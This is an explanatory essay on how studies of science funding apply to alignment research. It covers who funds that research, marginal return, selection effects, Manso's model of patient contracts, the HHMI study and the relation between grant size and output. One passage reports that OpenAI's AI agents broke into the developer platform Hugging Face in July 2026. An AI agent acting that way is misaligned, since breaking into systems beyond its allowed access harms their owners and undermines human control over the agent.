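# Funding Independent Alignment Researchers or Institutions: What Studies of Science Funding Show

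## Who receives money for alignment research, and what a funder has to decide

Alignment research studies how to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers and users intend, and how to detect when they do not. The companies that build the most capable systems pay for part of it. Much of the rest depends on donors, who have to choose among researchers working alone, small organisations, universities and those companies. Few people have measured the results of these choices in alignment. Economists and others who study science have measured the results of similar choices in other fields, mostly university biomedicine, and their findings bear on whom to fund, how much to give, for how long, and how to select recipients.

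A funder with $10 million for the coming year could pay stipends of $100,000 to a hundred people working alone. The same money pays for fewer people inside an organisation, because an employer also has to cover offices, managers, insurance and computing. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, a survey last updated in January 2025, found that total spending was 1.6 times wages at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and 3.3 times wages at Redwood Research, both nonprofits. Its rule of thumb is that a researcher costs an organisation about twice their salary, so $10 million pays for about 33 people at a salary of $150,000. The funder could instead make forty seed grants of $250,000, small first grants that let a person or group try something before larger funders will consider it. It could also pay for doctoral students in a professor's group, or for computing.

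### The recipients

Independent researchers live on grants or contracts and work alone, with no employer directing their research. The grants are small. The median grant from the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports many such researchers, was $25,000 by the *Overview*'s count. That covers a few months' living costs, and these researchers usually have no salary to fall back on, so they depend almost entirely on philanthropy.

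A small organisation is a research group, usually a nonprofit, with its own legal and management structure and up to a few dozen staff. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main donor is the technology investor Jaan Tallinn, gave such groups a median of $100,000 and an average of $274,000. At Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025, the median AI safety grant was $257,000 and the average was $1.67 million. The average is more than six times the median because a few very large grants account for most of the dollars. Redwood Research received one of the largest grants since then, $36 million in November 2025 (Smith, 2026, *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*). Small organisations depend on donors almost as heavily as individuals do. Ben Todd of the careers charity 80,000 Hours wrote in early 2025 that many of them got about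 80 per cent of their budget from one source.

Universities already pay their professors and maintain their buildings, so a grant to one mostly pays for students, junior researchers and equipment. In 2021, Open Philanthropy gave the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley $11 million over five years. Government funding has been modest. The US National Science Foundation set aside $20 million for AI safety research over 2023 and 2024, and $5 million of that came from Open Philanthropy. The *Overview* suggested that philanthropy was funding most of the academic groups that work specifically on alignment, though their host institutions would survive without it.

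Frontier companies (those that develop the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind) pay for alignment research out of revenue and investors' money. From here on, "lab" means the research arm of such a company. The same survey estimated that the safety teams at those three companies and a smaller one, Conjecture, cost roughly $32 million a year, with a range of $19 million to $54 million. It used headcounts from when Anthropic had 164 employees. Anthropic now has 5,300, so the estimate is useful only as a record of how small these teams were. AI companies also support outside researchers. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers them up to $50,000 in credits on Tinker, the company's platform, for safety work on models that anyone can download.

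### The money at the end of 2026

Funders seldom report alignment spending separately. Most report a total for "AI safety", which also includes policy work and training programmes, and the best public tally of the smaller funds stops in 2024. The closest current figure for alignment is the total granted by Coefficient Giving's technical AI safety team, which rose from $40 million in 2024 to more than $140 million in 2025, according to Julian Hazell, who works there. The funder's *Request for Proposals* for technical safety research gives the risk of misaligned AI systems as the main reason for funding the work.

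Other donors give far less. The Survival and Flourishing Fund spent about $30 million on AI safety in 2023, and the Long-Term Future Fund a little over $4 million. Todd estimated in early 2025 that more than half of all philanthropic money for AI safety came through Coefficient from Good Ventures, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna. Coefficient has since begun to draw on other donors. Berger (2026), in *2025 Letter from the CEO*, reports that it gave over $1 billion in 2025 across all its causes, which include global health and farm animals, and that over $200 million of this came from donors other than Good Ventures. By September 2026 it was on track to give $2 billion that year. If technical safety keeps its 2025 share of roughly 14 per cent, it would receive about $280 million, though Coefficient may well have changed how it divides its money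 among causes.

Much larger sums may come from the wealth of AI companies. Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Its seven co-founders have said they will give away 80 per cent of their equity, which was worth $112 billion at the offer price (Pollard, 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*). The company matches its employees' gifts of shares, and about half the staff take part in donation matching (Olson, 2026, *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*). Olson also valued the OpenAI Foundation's 26 per cent stake in OpenAI at about $130 billion. The stake would be worth about $220 billion at the $850 billion valuation that OpenAI reached earlier in the year, which suggests how uncertain all these figures are.

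In May 2026, Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated that this wealth would produce $370 billion in new philanthropic assets, or $37 billion a year if donors spent a tenth of that annually. By comparison, Fortune (2026) put all US charitable giving in 2025 at $617.2 billion. She assumed that both Anthropic and OpenAI would list their shares, and that the new donors would spend far faster than most rich people have.

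Events since September have weakened the first assumption. OpenAI has not listed, and Reuters' *Anthropic's post-debut stumble delivers reality check for AI trade* (2026) describes a listing next year as possible. Anthropic's shares traded at $87.28 on their second day, about 10 per cent below the first day's close, and by 24 November they had fallen below the $83 offer price (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic shares fall below their $83 IPO price for the first time*). Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, so the value of their giving will depend on a later price. Every 10 per cent off the offer price reduces the co-founders' pledge by about $11 billion, some eighty times what Coefficient's technical safety team granted in 2025. Even at half the offer price, $56 billion would remain. The fall makes the timing of the money less certain, but the pledges would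 still be far larger than anything the field has spent so far.

It is harder to say how much of this money will reach alignment. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) commits 5 per cent of its shares to a new fund, subject to stockholder approval, but keeps safety and interpretability research inside the company. Its example of what the fund might address is the effects of AI on jobs. The OpenAI Foundation's AI Resilience programme supports technical work on reducing AI's risks. The foundation also has a large life sciences programme, for which *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) announced more than $125 million in grants for scientific datasets alone. Charities working on global poverty and animal welfare are preparing for the same donors. Still, 1 per cent of $37 billion would be $370 million a year, more than two and a half times Coefficient's 2025 figure.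 Only a few dozen people in the world evaluate such grants for a living.

Stan (2026) points out in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that the budget for independent scrutiny of AI companies now rises and falls with investors' valuations of those companies. Alignment research has already faced a similar risk on a smaller scale. The FTX Future Fund, built on a cryptocurrency fortune, gave AI safety projects about $32 million between February and August 2022. It closed that November when FTX went bankrupt, and many recipients of its later grants had to return the money.

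### Marginal return and additionality

A funder deciding where to spend the next million dollars needs to know what that million will add. The marginal return is the value the next dollar produces, not the average value of all the dollars so far. Additionality is the share of the funded work that would not have happened without the grant. Both can reverse a ranking of funding options, as an invented case shows.

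Suppose an organisation with a budget of $4 million produced 20 useful results last year, or five per million dollars, while ten independent researchers, on $100,000 each, would produce four results for $1 million. The organisation has the higher average. But it has already hired the best people it could find and started on its most promising ideas, so another $1 million would yield only three more results, a lower marginal return than the individuals offer. Now suppose the individuals would have done half of their work without the grant, on savings or in the evenings, while the organisation has no other way to pay for its expansion. The grant to the organisation then adds more, at three results compared with two for the individuals.

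"Would have happened anyway" covers two situations. If a researcher would have worked unpaid, the grant mostly makes that person's life easier. If another donor would have paid, the grant frees that donor's money to support something else, which recovers part of the grant's value.

Additionality is also easier to claim than to check. Redwood is one of two outside groups that OpenAI brought in after its AI agents broke into the developer platform Hugging Face in July 2026. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, told Smith that safety infrastructure of Redwood's kind "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support". That is plausible for philanthropy as a whole, but it doesn't establish whether another donor would have covered some of the latest $36 million, or what Redwood would have done with half as much.

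### Separating the effect of money from the choice of whom to fund

Suppose a funder finds after five years that its grantees published six papers each, while the applicants it turned down published three. The money may explain some of that gap, but some of it surely comes from the funder having picked stronger people, who would have published more anyway. This preexisting difference between funded and unfunded researchers is called a selection effect. Researchers who study science funding have four main ways to remove it.

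The simplest method is a matched comparison, in which the researcher compares each grantee with an unfunded scientist of the same age, field and publication record. If the matched scientists published five papers, the apparent effect shrinks from three papers to one. But selectors also see things that never enter a database, such as a good research plan or an enthusiastic referee, and matching cannot account for them.

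A before-and-after comparison with a control group accounts for some of those hidden differences. If grantees went from four papers in the five years before the grant to six in the five years after, and a control group of unfunded scientists went from three to four, the estimated effect is (6 − 4) − (4 − 3) = 1 paper. The subtraction removes any fixed advantage the grantees had. The estimate is valid only if both groups' output would have changed by the same amount without the grant, and a good selector may be picking people whose output was about to rise anyway.

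When a panel scores its applicants and funds everyone above a cutoff, researchers can compare those just above it with those just below. If the cutoff is 70, applicants who scored 71 and 69 are probably much alike, and which of them got the money was close to luck. This design needs many applicants near the cutoff, and it doesn't show what funding does for those who scored 95. That matters less to a funder deciding whether to spend a little more or less, because a small change in budget would affect the people near the cutoff. Rejected applicants often find money elsewhere, and then the study compares one grant with another, even though the reader thinks it compares a grant with no funding.

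Random assignment is the cleanest of the four. The funder screens out weak applications and draws lots among the rest, so winners and losers differ only by chance. Few funders have been willing to do this. Even a perfect lottery does not capture effects on third parties, such as a student who learns from a grantee or a rival who drops a project because someone else got the money.

### What a citation percentile measures

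All of these designs compare outcomes, which most of the studies measure by citations, the number of times later papers refer to a given paper. Older papers have had longer to collect citations, and some fields cite more than others, so researchers rank each paper against others from the same field and year. They commonly use the top 1 per cent of that ranking as a working definition of a breakthrough, meaning a result far more valuable than most.

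The percentile reflects how often other authors cited a paper within a few years, which is only loosely related to the paper's value. Review articles and handy tools are often cited without contributing much discovery, while some important results are not widely cited for a decade. A finding that a promising safety method fails could save other groups years of work but receive few citations. The measure suits alignment worse than biomedicine because alignment researchers publish much of their work as web posts and company reports, which citation databases cover badly. Some of the most useful results may also be changes to a company's training methods that nobody publishes.

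Measuring rare outcomes also requires large samples. Among 200 papers of ordinary quality, an average of two will be in the top 1 per cent. Chance alone will produce four or more about one time in seven, so twice the expected number is only weak evidence that a programme of that size produces better papers than usual.

### Three positions about where the money should go

Donors and researchers who disagree about how to divide an alignment budget tend to have different beliefs about what research needs. Some think individuals are cheaper to fund and more original, because a stipend costs a fraction of what a staffed position does and someone with no employer can follow an idea that no manager would approve. If they are right, people working alone should produce unusual and valuable work more often, per dollar, than people in groups.

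Others think organisations make people more productive because colleagues catch mistakes, managers end failing projects, and engineers and administrators take over work that a lone researcher does badly. If they are right, the same person should produce more after joining a good group, and the gain should exceed the extra cost of employing them.

The argument for funding the labs is that they have the most capable models, including some they have not released, and the computing power to run large experiments on them. On this view, alignment work done without either will be about the wrong systems. Universities can claim a weaker version of the same advantage over people working at home. A donor would need evidence that this access changes the results, and that a grant pays for work the company or university would not have funded itself.

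## Funding a person or funding a project

A grant to an individual can still be project-based. If a donor pays someone $50,000 to test whether a monitoring method catches deceptive answers, and judges both the application and the final report on that test, the grant is for a project. A person-based grant is awarded on the researcher's merits and lets them choose what to work on. Organisations can receive either kind, since a donor can pay for a specified study or give general support to a group whose director they trust. The argument that individuals do more original work because no manager has to approve their ideas therefore depends on the terms of the grant. Someone working alone on a tightly specified project may have less freedom than an employee with a permissive manager.

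Few grants fund purely a person or purely a project. The usual example of funding a person is the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a US charity that appoints accomplished biomedical scientists as "investigators" and supports their laboratories for years. The usual example of funding a project is the R01, the standard research grant of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Nintil, a blog that has examined the evidence on both, notes that HHMI candidates submit a CV and a research summary of about 3,000 words, while sample R01 applications are more than five times as long. But R01 panels are probably swayed by an applicant's reputation, and HHMI may pass over a talented scientist whose plans look unpromising. R01 holders have often done part of the proposed work before they apply, and they spend some of the money on other ideas. Nintil's guess is that NIH funding might be 80 per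 cent about the project and HHMI funding 70 per cent about the person.

Person-based grants also tend to come with longer terms, more money, richer feedback and more tolerance of failure, meaning that the funder keeps supporting someone whose early attempts did not work. But none of these features is part of the definition. A donor who gives a mathematician $30,000 for six months and asks no questions has made a short, small person-based grant. A government that commits for ten years to building one instrument has funded a project, generously and patiently. Comparing HHMI investigators with R01 holders means comparing all of these features at once. Donors to alignment research need to know which features cause any difference in results, because they can supply some far more cheaply than others.

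### Why forgiving early failure can pay

The main theoretical case for tolerance comes from Manso (2011), in *Motivating Innovation*. In his model a funder pays a researcher over two periods, each of which ends in success or failure. In each period the researcher can shirk, exploit a conventional method whose chance of success everyone knows, or explore a new method whose chance nobody knows. Write p₁ for the conventional method's chance, E[p₂] for the new method's expected chance before anyone has tried it, and E[p₂|S] for its expected chance once it has succeeded. Manso assumes that

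E[p₂] < p₁ < E[p₂|S].

The new method looks worse at the start, but one success would make it look better than the old one.

Suppose the conventional method works half the time, and the new method either always works or never does, with a 40 per cent chance that it always works. Two rounds of the conventional method produce one success on average. A researcher who explores has a 40 per cent chance of succeeding in the first period, and then succeeds again. The other 60 per cent of the time the first period fails, the researcher goes back to the conventional method, and the second period succeeds half the time. That comes to 0.4 + 0.4 + (0.6 × 0.5) = 1.1 successes. Exploring is the better plan even though it is more likely to fail at first, because the researcher learns something that can guide the second period. In general, exploring is worthwhile when

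E[p₂] ≥ p₁ − p₁(E[p₂|S] − p₁) / (1 + E[p₂|S] − p₁).

With these numbers the right-hand side is one third, so the new method is worth trying whenever its chance of working is above one third. The funder should accept the gap between a half and a third as an early loss in return for information.

The funder can see the researcher's results but not the method used, so it has to influence the choice of method through payments. Suppose that shirking succeeds 20 per cent of the time and that either method takes one unit of effort per period. Manso's formulas then give the cheapest contract that makes exploring worth the researcher's while. It pays nothing at the end of the first period, whatever the result. At the end of the second, it pays about 4.4 units after two successes, 3.3 after a failure followed by a success, and nothing if the second period ends in failure. A researcher with only one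 success is therefore paid only if it came in the second period.

An early bonus would work badly because the conventional method is more likely to earn it. Waiting also gives the funder better evidence, since someone who explores succeeds twice in a row 40 per cent of the time, compared with only 25 per cent for someone who sticks with the conventional method.

For riskier methods, an early failure can instead be the better sign that the researcher tried something new. If the new method has a 30 per cent chance of succeeding at first and 60 per cent after a success, a researcher who tries it will fail in the first period 70 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for the conventional method, and will succeed twice only 18 per cent of the time. The cheapest contract may then pay for early failure and also offer a late reward large enough to discourage shirking. These odds would not justify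 trying the method over two periods alone, but Manso points out that a longer horizon, or a team that can share a discovery, justifies a larger early sacrifice.

The funder must be able to commit to these terms in advance. If it can only offer contracts for one period at a time, rewarding an early success pushes the researcher towards the conventional method, and rewarding an early failure pushes them towards doing nothing. When exploring takes enough extra effort, no series of short contracts will motivate it. Threatening to end the funding after a failure discourages shirking but also makes the conventional method more attractive. The researcher also needs feedback, because they cannot decide whether to continue without knowing how the first attempt went.

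Another model leads to nearly opposite advice. Vilkkumaa and colleagues (2015) found that a funder who wants breakthroughs should start many projects and stop those that show little early promise. Nintil objects that they treat the supply of projects as fixed. If researchers know that the funder stops projects early, they may never propose slow ones. Starting many projects and stopping most is sensible where good long projects show early promise, but elsewhere it selects for work that gets quick results.

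Manso's argument is about the timing of rewards and does not require funders to choose people over projects. A project grant with a patient sponsor and a generous renewal would meet its conditions, while an unconditional six-month stipend with no prospect of renewal would not. The model also assumes that the funder can recognise success by the end of the second period, which donors to alignment research often cannot do.

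### A test with a lemonade stand

Ederer and Manso tested the theory on 379 people in a laboratory at Harvard Business School (*Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?*, 2013). Each person ran a simulated lemonade stand for 20 periods, choosing its location, price and recipe. They received a letter from the "previous manager", who described a strategy that worked fairly well in the business district and said he had never tried another location. The best location was the school, but it required a very different recipe and price, so anyone who moved there was likely to lose money at first.

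Ederer and Manso randomly assigned the participants to different pay schemes. Some received a fixed wage, and others received half of all their profits. A third group had a version of Manso's contract, which paid nothing for the first ten periods and half the profits from the last ten. By the final period, 80 per cent of this group were selling at the school, compared with 60 per cent of those on a fixed wage and 40 per cent of those who received half of all their profits.

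The two less successful schemes fell short for different reasons. People whose pay depended on profits from the start mostly adjusted the recipe they had inherited, and those who disliked risk explored least. People on a fixed wage were free to experiment but did so less carefully than those under the delayed contract. Of the fixed-wage group, 55 per cent kept a proper record of their choices and profits, compared with 82 per cent under the delayed contract. The delayed contract clearly outperformed both schemes, while the difference between the fixed wage and ordinary performance pay was only weakly significant.

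Two further groups had the delayed contract, but a participant's game would end early if their profits in the first ten periods fell below 800 "francs", the experiment's currency. In the group with only this threat, 45 per cent found the best location, so the threat removed most of the contract's benefit. Ederer and Manso promised each participant in the other group 250 francs if their game ended early, and 65 per cent of that group found the best location.

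Contracts were assigned at random, so these differences cannot come from selection. But the setting was very different from research. A session lasted about an hour and paid $24 on average, a better strategy was certain to exist, and the players had been told that nobody had looked for it. Players could also reach the termination threshold without exploring. The experiment is good evidence that the timing of rewards changes how people search, but the effect could be much smaller in a laboratory where most new ideas are wrong.

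### The Howard Hughes investigators

The best-known evidence from working scientists is *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011), which compared 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 NIH-funded scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes. HHMI let its investigators change direction. They regarded their first review as rather lax, with reviewers caring more about whether they had begun uncertain new projects than about finished achievements. Azoulay and colleagues checked this perception and found that the second review depended much more on performance. These terms are close to the contract in Manso's model, which is lenient at first and judges results later.

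To correct for selection, they combined a before-and-after comparison with propensity-score weighting, a refinement of matching. They estimated how likely HHMI was to appoint someone with each prize winner's career up to that point, and gave more weight to the winners who most resembled the appointees.

According to the published estimates, as reported by Nintil, an appointment raised a scientist's total output of papers by 39 per cent and the number of papers in the top 1 per cent by citations by 96 per cent. A 2009 draft had put the gains at 34 and 98 per cent. With only 73 investigators, modest changes to the sample or the weights could easily explain these differences, and the conclusion is the same. The more important change concerns the control groups. The draft also compared the investigators with a second group, of NIH-funded scientists, and found smaller and imprecise effects, whereas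 the abstract of the published article mentions only one control group. Readers who see only the 96 per cent figure will therefore have too much confidence in it.

#### Did the investigators take more risks?

Azoulay and colleagues also looked for signs that the investigators had explored new directions. The investigators' papers had newer keywords than the control group's, and their keywords changed more after the appointment. A wider range of journals cited their work, but this result depends on the statistical adjustment. In Nintil's unadjusted figures, the two groups' journal diversity is about equal before and after the appointment.

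Failed papers are a more direct sign of risk-taking. For each scientist, Azoulay and colleagues found the least cited paper from before the appointment and counted the later papers that did worse, after adjusting for the papers' age. HHMI investigators published 35 per cent more of these flops than the control group. This is evidence against the idea that HHMI merely picked people whose work was about to improve across the board, since such people should have had fewer flops.

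The rise in flops is weaker evidence of greater risk-taking than it first appears. Total output rose by 39 per cent and flops rose by roughly as much, so their share of the investigators' papers hardly changed. A bigger laboratory running more experiments of the same kind would produce that pattern. But if the number of top papers rose by 96 per cent, their share rose by about 41 per cent (1.96 ÷ 1.39 = 1.41). Higher output alone does not explain that increase, though better equipment, better students or better people might.

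#### Were they better scientists to begin with?

HHMI's jury looks for candidates who have already had a "big hit", a high-impact paper that their former supervisor did not co-author. Nintil calculates that before their appointments, the investigators already averaged 2.28 times as many top 1 per cent papers as the control group. By the end of the period that Azoulay and colleagues studied, the ratio had risen by only 16 per cent, to 2.65.

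Those raw totals understate any change because they include papers from before the appointment. If the control scientists published as many top papers afterwards as before, the later papers alone would show a ratio of about 3.0, a third higher than 2.28. That is still far below a 96 per cent rise, and the rest of the estimate comes from the weighting and other adjustments. These are reasonable, since a raw comparison is also unfair, but they rely heavily on the assumption that two scientists with the same record were equally likely to do well later. Some prize winners with outstanding early records had been lucky and would do less well later. If HHMI's jury could tell luck from talent better than is possible from a publication list, the scientists it chose would decline less, and the difference would be counted as an effect of the appointment.

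Nintil also points out that the most successful control scientist ended with 38 top papers and the most successful HHMI investigator with 144. That comparison is weaker evidence, because the appointment may have contributed to the 144. HHMI investigators also trained almost five times as many future winners of early-career prizes, but that could be because they supervised well or because the best students applied to the most famous laboratories.

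#### Money and prestige

An HHMI appointment brings money as well as freedom. In a later comparison of its own awards, NIH estimated that HHMI gave each investigator appointed in 2005 roughly $960,000 a year. Some of this replaces other funding. In Nintil's figures, the investigators had received 1.35 times as much NIH money as the control group before their appointments, but only 0.82 times as much by the end. They were still probably better funded overall, and the study's design doesn't separate the effect of a larger budget from that of freedom or patience. The new keywords suggest that the investigators changed direction, which a larger budget alone need not cause. However, extra money can also let scientists pursue side projects they would otherwise have to drop.

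A donor needs to know what the same money would have bought elsewhere. If an appointment costs twice as much as ordinary funding, a 96 per cent increase in top papers means almost the same number of top papers per dollar, and a 39 per cent increase in all papers means about 30 per cent fewer papers per dollar.

Prestige could also raise citations without any change in the work, if other scientists cite a paper because an HHMI investigator wrote it. Azoulay, Stuart and Wang tested this in *Matthew: Effect or Fable?* (2014) by tracking citations to papers that investigators had published before HHMI appointed them. The appointment could not have improved those papers, so any extra citations afterwards must come from the author's new status. They found a small, short-lived increase. Prestige is therefore unlikely to account for much of the 96 per cent, although it may have helped investigators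 in other ways, such as recruiting.

Azoulay and colleagues described the typical R01 as lasting three years, a figure they got by pooling grants made between 1960 and 2002. Nintil found that fewer than 10 per cent of R01s ran for three years or less in the period before their article appeared. The difference in time horizon that the study relies on had therefore already narrowed by the time it was published.

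### Other person-based programmes

NIH began its own attempt at funding people, the Director's Pioneer Award, in 2004. Applicants submitted a five-page essay and three letters of reference but no budget, and finalists had an interview. Winners received $500,000 a year for five years and had to spend at least 51 per cent of their research effort on the award. The award was never based purely on the person, because the research had to depart substantially from anything the applicant had done before. The 2026 round offers $700,000 a year in direct costs, according to NJIT's *NIH Director’s Pioneer Award (DP1 Clinical Trial Optional)*.

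*Evaluation of the NIH Director's Pioneer Award Program* (Anderson, 2013) summarises an NIH-commissioned evaluation that compared the first 35 winners with R01 holders in similar fields, at similar institutions and career stages. The Pioneers published more papers per award but about the same number per dollar, since the matched R01s had cost roughly half as much in total.

The evaluators also asked 94 experts to rate up to five of each scientist's best papers, with funding acknowledgements removed. The experts rated the Pioneers' work clearly higher for innovation and impact. Some of this advantage arises because a laboratory with twice the budget has more papers from which to choose its best five. Anderson cautioned that the gap could come from the size of the award or from features such as its flexibility.

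Experts rated 39 HHMI investigators appointed in 2005 about level with the NIH Pioneers, even though HHMI spent more per head, renewed about 80 per cent of its appointments after five years, and kept its investigators for 15 years on average. HHMI investigators published more papers and in higher-ranked journals, but not more papers per dollar. If a 15-year horizon were the main source of innovation, they should have been clearly more innovative than people with a single five-year award. But with fewer than 40 people in each group, the evaluation could easily have missed a moderate difference, and NIH had chosen the Pioneers specifically to pursue new directions.

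A cleaner test of freedom would hold the money constant. The National Institute of General Medical Sciences, part of NIH, came close to this with its Maximizing Investigators' Research Award (MIRA, grant code R35). Under the plan described by Government Executive (2014), a single award of $150,000 to $750,000 a year would cover all the institute-supported research in a laboratory. It would last five years, compared with about four for the institute's average R01. A scientist who exchanges two R01s for one MIRA of the same size gains flexibility and perhaps an extra year, but no extra money. If MIRA holders then outperformed comparable R01 holders, that would be much stronger evidence for freedom itself than the HHMI study can offer. The comparison would still need to correct for which scientists choose to make the exchange.

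Canada's experience shows a different problem with funding people, which lies in how funders choose them. Its national health research agency introduced Foundation Grants in 2014 to support whole research programmes, usually for seven years, and gave heavy weight to the applicant's record. A parallel scheme judged the proposed project. Witteman and colleagues, in *Are Gender Gaps Due to Evaluations of the Applicant or the Science?* (2019), analysed almost 24,000 applications to the agency. After they adjusted for age and field, men's success rate was 0.9 percentage points higher than women's where reviewers concentrated on the science, and 4.0 points higher where they concentrated on the applicant's calibre. The agency announced the end of Foundation Grants in 2019.

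Reviewers may have judged women's records unfairly, or the records may have reflected earlier disadvantages such as less funding and fewer invitations. Either way, a funder who selects people mainly on their careers perpetuates the disadvantages they have already faced. A funder of alignment research who selects people by reputation similarly disadvantages anyone outside the circle that forms those reputations, including researchers in countries where the funder knows nobody.

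*Funding Model and Creativity in Science* (Wang, Lee and Walsh, 2018) compared papers that Japanese scientists produced with competitive project grants and with block funding, which universities give their staff without a proposal or a contest. Project-funded papers were more novel on average, as measured by unusual combinations of references, which counts against the view that proposals stifle originality. But only scientists of high standing showed this advantage, and among junior researchers and women, block-funded papers were more novel.

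The most likely explanation is that panels accept odd ideas from eminent people but reject them from unknown ones, so unknown researchers propose safer work. The study compared papers rather than running an experiment, so scientists may have used each source of money for different kinds of work. It still complicates the lesson from HHMI, which gives freedom to people whose standing would probably get their unusual projects through a panel anyway. Freedom may add more for researchers without that standing, who are also the hardest for a funder to judge.

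### An HHMI appointment beside an alignment stipend

Most independent alignment researchers are in that position. People sometimes cite the HHMI study to support giving them individual grants, arguing that HHMI and such grants both fund people rather than projects. The table compares the HHMI terms that Anderson and Nintil describe with those of a typical six- to twelve-month stipend.

| Feature | HHMI appointment | Stipend for an independent alignment researcher |
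|---|---|---|
| Basis of selection | A strong record, including a major independent result | Often a short plan of work and references, with little record |
| Freedom to change direction | Explicit, and reviewers encourage it | Usually wide in practice, though the application may describe a project |
| Length | Five years in the 1990s, now seven | Six to twelve months |
| Renewal | About 80 per cent, with an average stay of some 15 years | A fresh application, with no promise |
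| If funding ends | Two years of reduced support | Usually nothing |
| Money | About $600,000 a year in direct costs for the 2005 class, plus salary and equipment | Living costs, sometimes with a little for computing |
| Surroundings | A university laboratory with students and colleagues | Whatever the researcher can arrange |
| Feedback | Formal scientific review before renewal | Varies, and may be only a decision on the next application |

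The two have little in common except freedom, and even that is partly nominal. Someone on a six-month stipend who has to apply again after four months needs results by then, and will be tempted to choose a question that can produce them. In Manso's terms, this is a series of short contracts with a threat of termination, the arrangement least suited to exploring. For a researcher who does not expect a renewal, the stipend is closer to the fixed wage in the lemonade experiment, which leaves people free to explore but gives them no particular reason to do it well.

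Some of the missing features are expensive. Nobody can give a hundred independent researchers the budget of a university laboratory, and a seven-year commitment to someone with no record would often be a mistake. Others cost little. A funder could promise to count a well-documented negative result in favour of renewal, and could assign each grantee an adviser who comments on the work before the next application. It could also make an exit payment to grantees it does not renew, as in the version of the lemonade experiment where the share of people who found the best location rose from 45 to 65 per cent. Three months' pay on a $100,000 stipend is $25,000, so if half the grantees were not renewed, the payments would add 12.5 per cent to the cost of the programme. That would be worth paying if it persuaded even a modest number of people to attempt something harder, although no one has tried the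 experiment with researchers.

The difference in selection is harder to correct. HHMI gave freedom to scientists who had already shown that they could find an important problem and solve it without a supervisor. A newcomer to alignment has usually not had the chance to show this. Shirking is a small risk with people who have spent fifteen years building a laboratory and a larger one with a stranger working from home. The stranger is also more likely to spend a year unknowingly on a question someone else has settled. A modest project grant may be a better first step for a newcomer, because it produces a record that a funder could later use to justify a longer award with fewer conditions.

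## Grant size and grant length

In 2013 Times Higher Education reported that many funders, including the UK research councils and the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, had moved to longer and larger grants for fewer people. They believed that concentrating money on the best researchers would do the most for science. Most studies that compare grant size with published output suggest instead that smaller grants to more people would produce more. But these studies mainly cover professors whose universities already pay their salaries, so the results may not hold for people who live on their grants.

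### How much more a larger grant produces

Economists often describe the relation between a researcher's funding and output with the formula

y = A·x^b

where x is the funding, y is the output (papers, say), and A measures how much this researcher gets done with a given sum. The exponent b is the elasticity of output, the percentage rise in output that follows a one per cent rise in funding. If b is 1, doubling a grant doubles the output. If b is 0.6, doubling the grant raises output by only 52 per cent, so the second half of the money buys about half as much as the first.

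If a researcher with a grant of size G produces A·G^b, then dividing a budget X equally among n equally productive researchers produces n·A·(X/n)^b in total. This is n^(1−b) times what one of them would produce with the whole budget, so splitting the budget increases output if b is below 1 and reduces it if b is above 1. With b at 0.6, for example, ten grants of $100,000 produce 10^0.4, or about 2.5, times as much as one grant of $1 million.

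Fixed costs limit how small grants should be. Without them, a b below 1 would mean that the funder should keep dividing the money until each grant was worth a few dollars. Suppose the first $80,000 of every grant goes on things that produce nothing by themselves, such as equipment, accounting and the months a newcomer spends learning the field. Ten grants of $100,000 then leave $20,000 each for productive work, while one grant of $1 million leaves $920,000. With b at 0.6, the two choices produce about the same total output, and grants of an intermediate size produce more. The table gives total output from $1 million for the same b, counting the output of a single grant as 1.

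| Number of grants | Size of each | Output with no fixed costs | Output with $80,000 of fixed costs per grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,000,000 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | $500,000 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| 5 | $200,000 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| 10 | $100,000 | 2.5 | 1.0 |

If each grant has a fixed cost of f, the best grant size is f/(1−b). With f at $80,000 and b at 0.6, that is $200,000. If b were 0.9, it would be $800,000. A donor therefore needs rough estimates of both f and b, but the published studies estimate only b.

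The example also assumes that every recipient is equally good. Even without fixed costs, one researcher with $1 million would produce more than ten with $100,000 each if that person got more than 2.5 times as much done with the same money. With diminishing returns, total output is highest when each person receives an amount proportional to A^(1/(1−b)), because the marginal return is then the same for everyone. Someone twice as productive as a colleague should receive 5.7 times as much money if b is 0.6, and 2.7 times as much if b is 0.3. The case for small, equal grants therefore depends as much on funders being unable to tell who is good as on diminishing returns.

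### What Canadian professors did with more money

Canada's main science funder, the Natural Sciences and Engineering Research Council, traditionally gave small grants to most of the scientists who applied. In *Big Science vs. Little Science*, Fortin and Currie (2013) compared the size of the grants that 374 researchers won from it in 2002 with the papers each researcher published over four years. Their estimates of b are below. An asterisk marks estimates that are not statistically distinguishable from 1, the value at which output rises in proportion to money.

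| Measure of output | Animal biology | Chemistry | Ecology and evolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 0.40 | 0.84* | 0.39 |
| Citations to those papers | 0.76* | 1.14* | 0.73* |
| Citations to the best paper | 0.57 | 0.79* | 0.58 |
| Papers in roughly the top 5 per cent | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.43 |

Fortin and Currie conclude that impact per dollar stays constant or falls as grants grow. This is fair, but five of the twelve estimates are compatible with no fall. The evidence for diminishing returns is strongest for the number of highly cited papers, which is the opposite of what funders expect when they concentrate money in the hope of major discoveries.

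Grant size explained at most 28 per cent of the variation between researchers, and only 3 per cent in some cases. Because so much of the variation has other causes, a funder looking for one outstanding paper does well to support more people. Fortin and Currie compared one researcher on twice the average grant with two researchers on average grants. The well-funded researcher's best paper would attract 58 per cent more citations than the best paper of one average-funded researcher, but 14 per cent fewer than the pair's best paper, because the pair had two chances.

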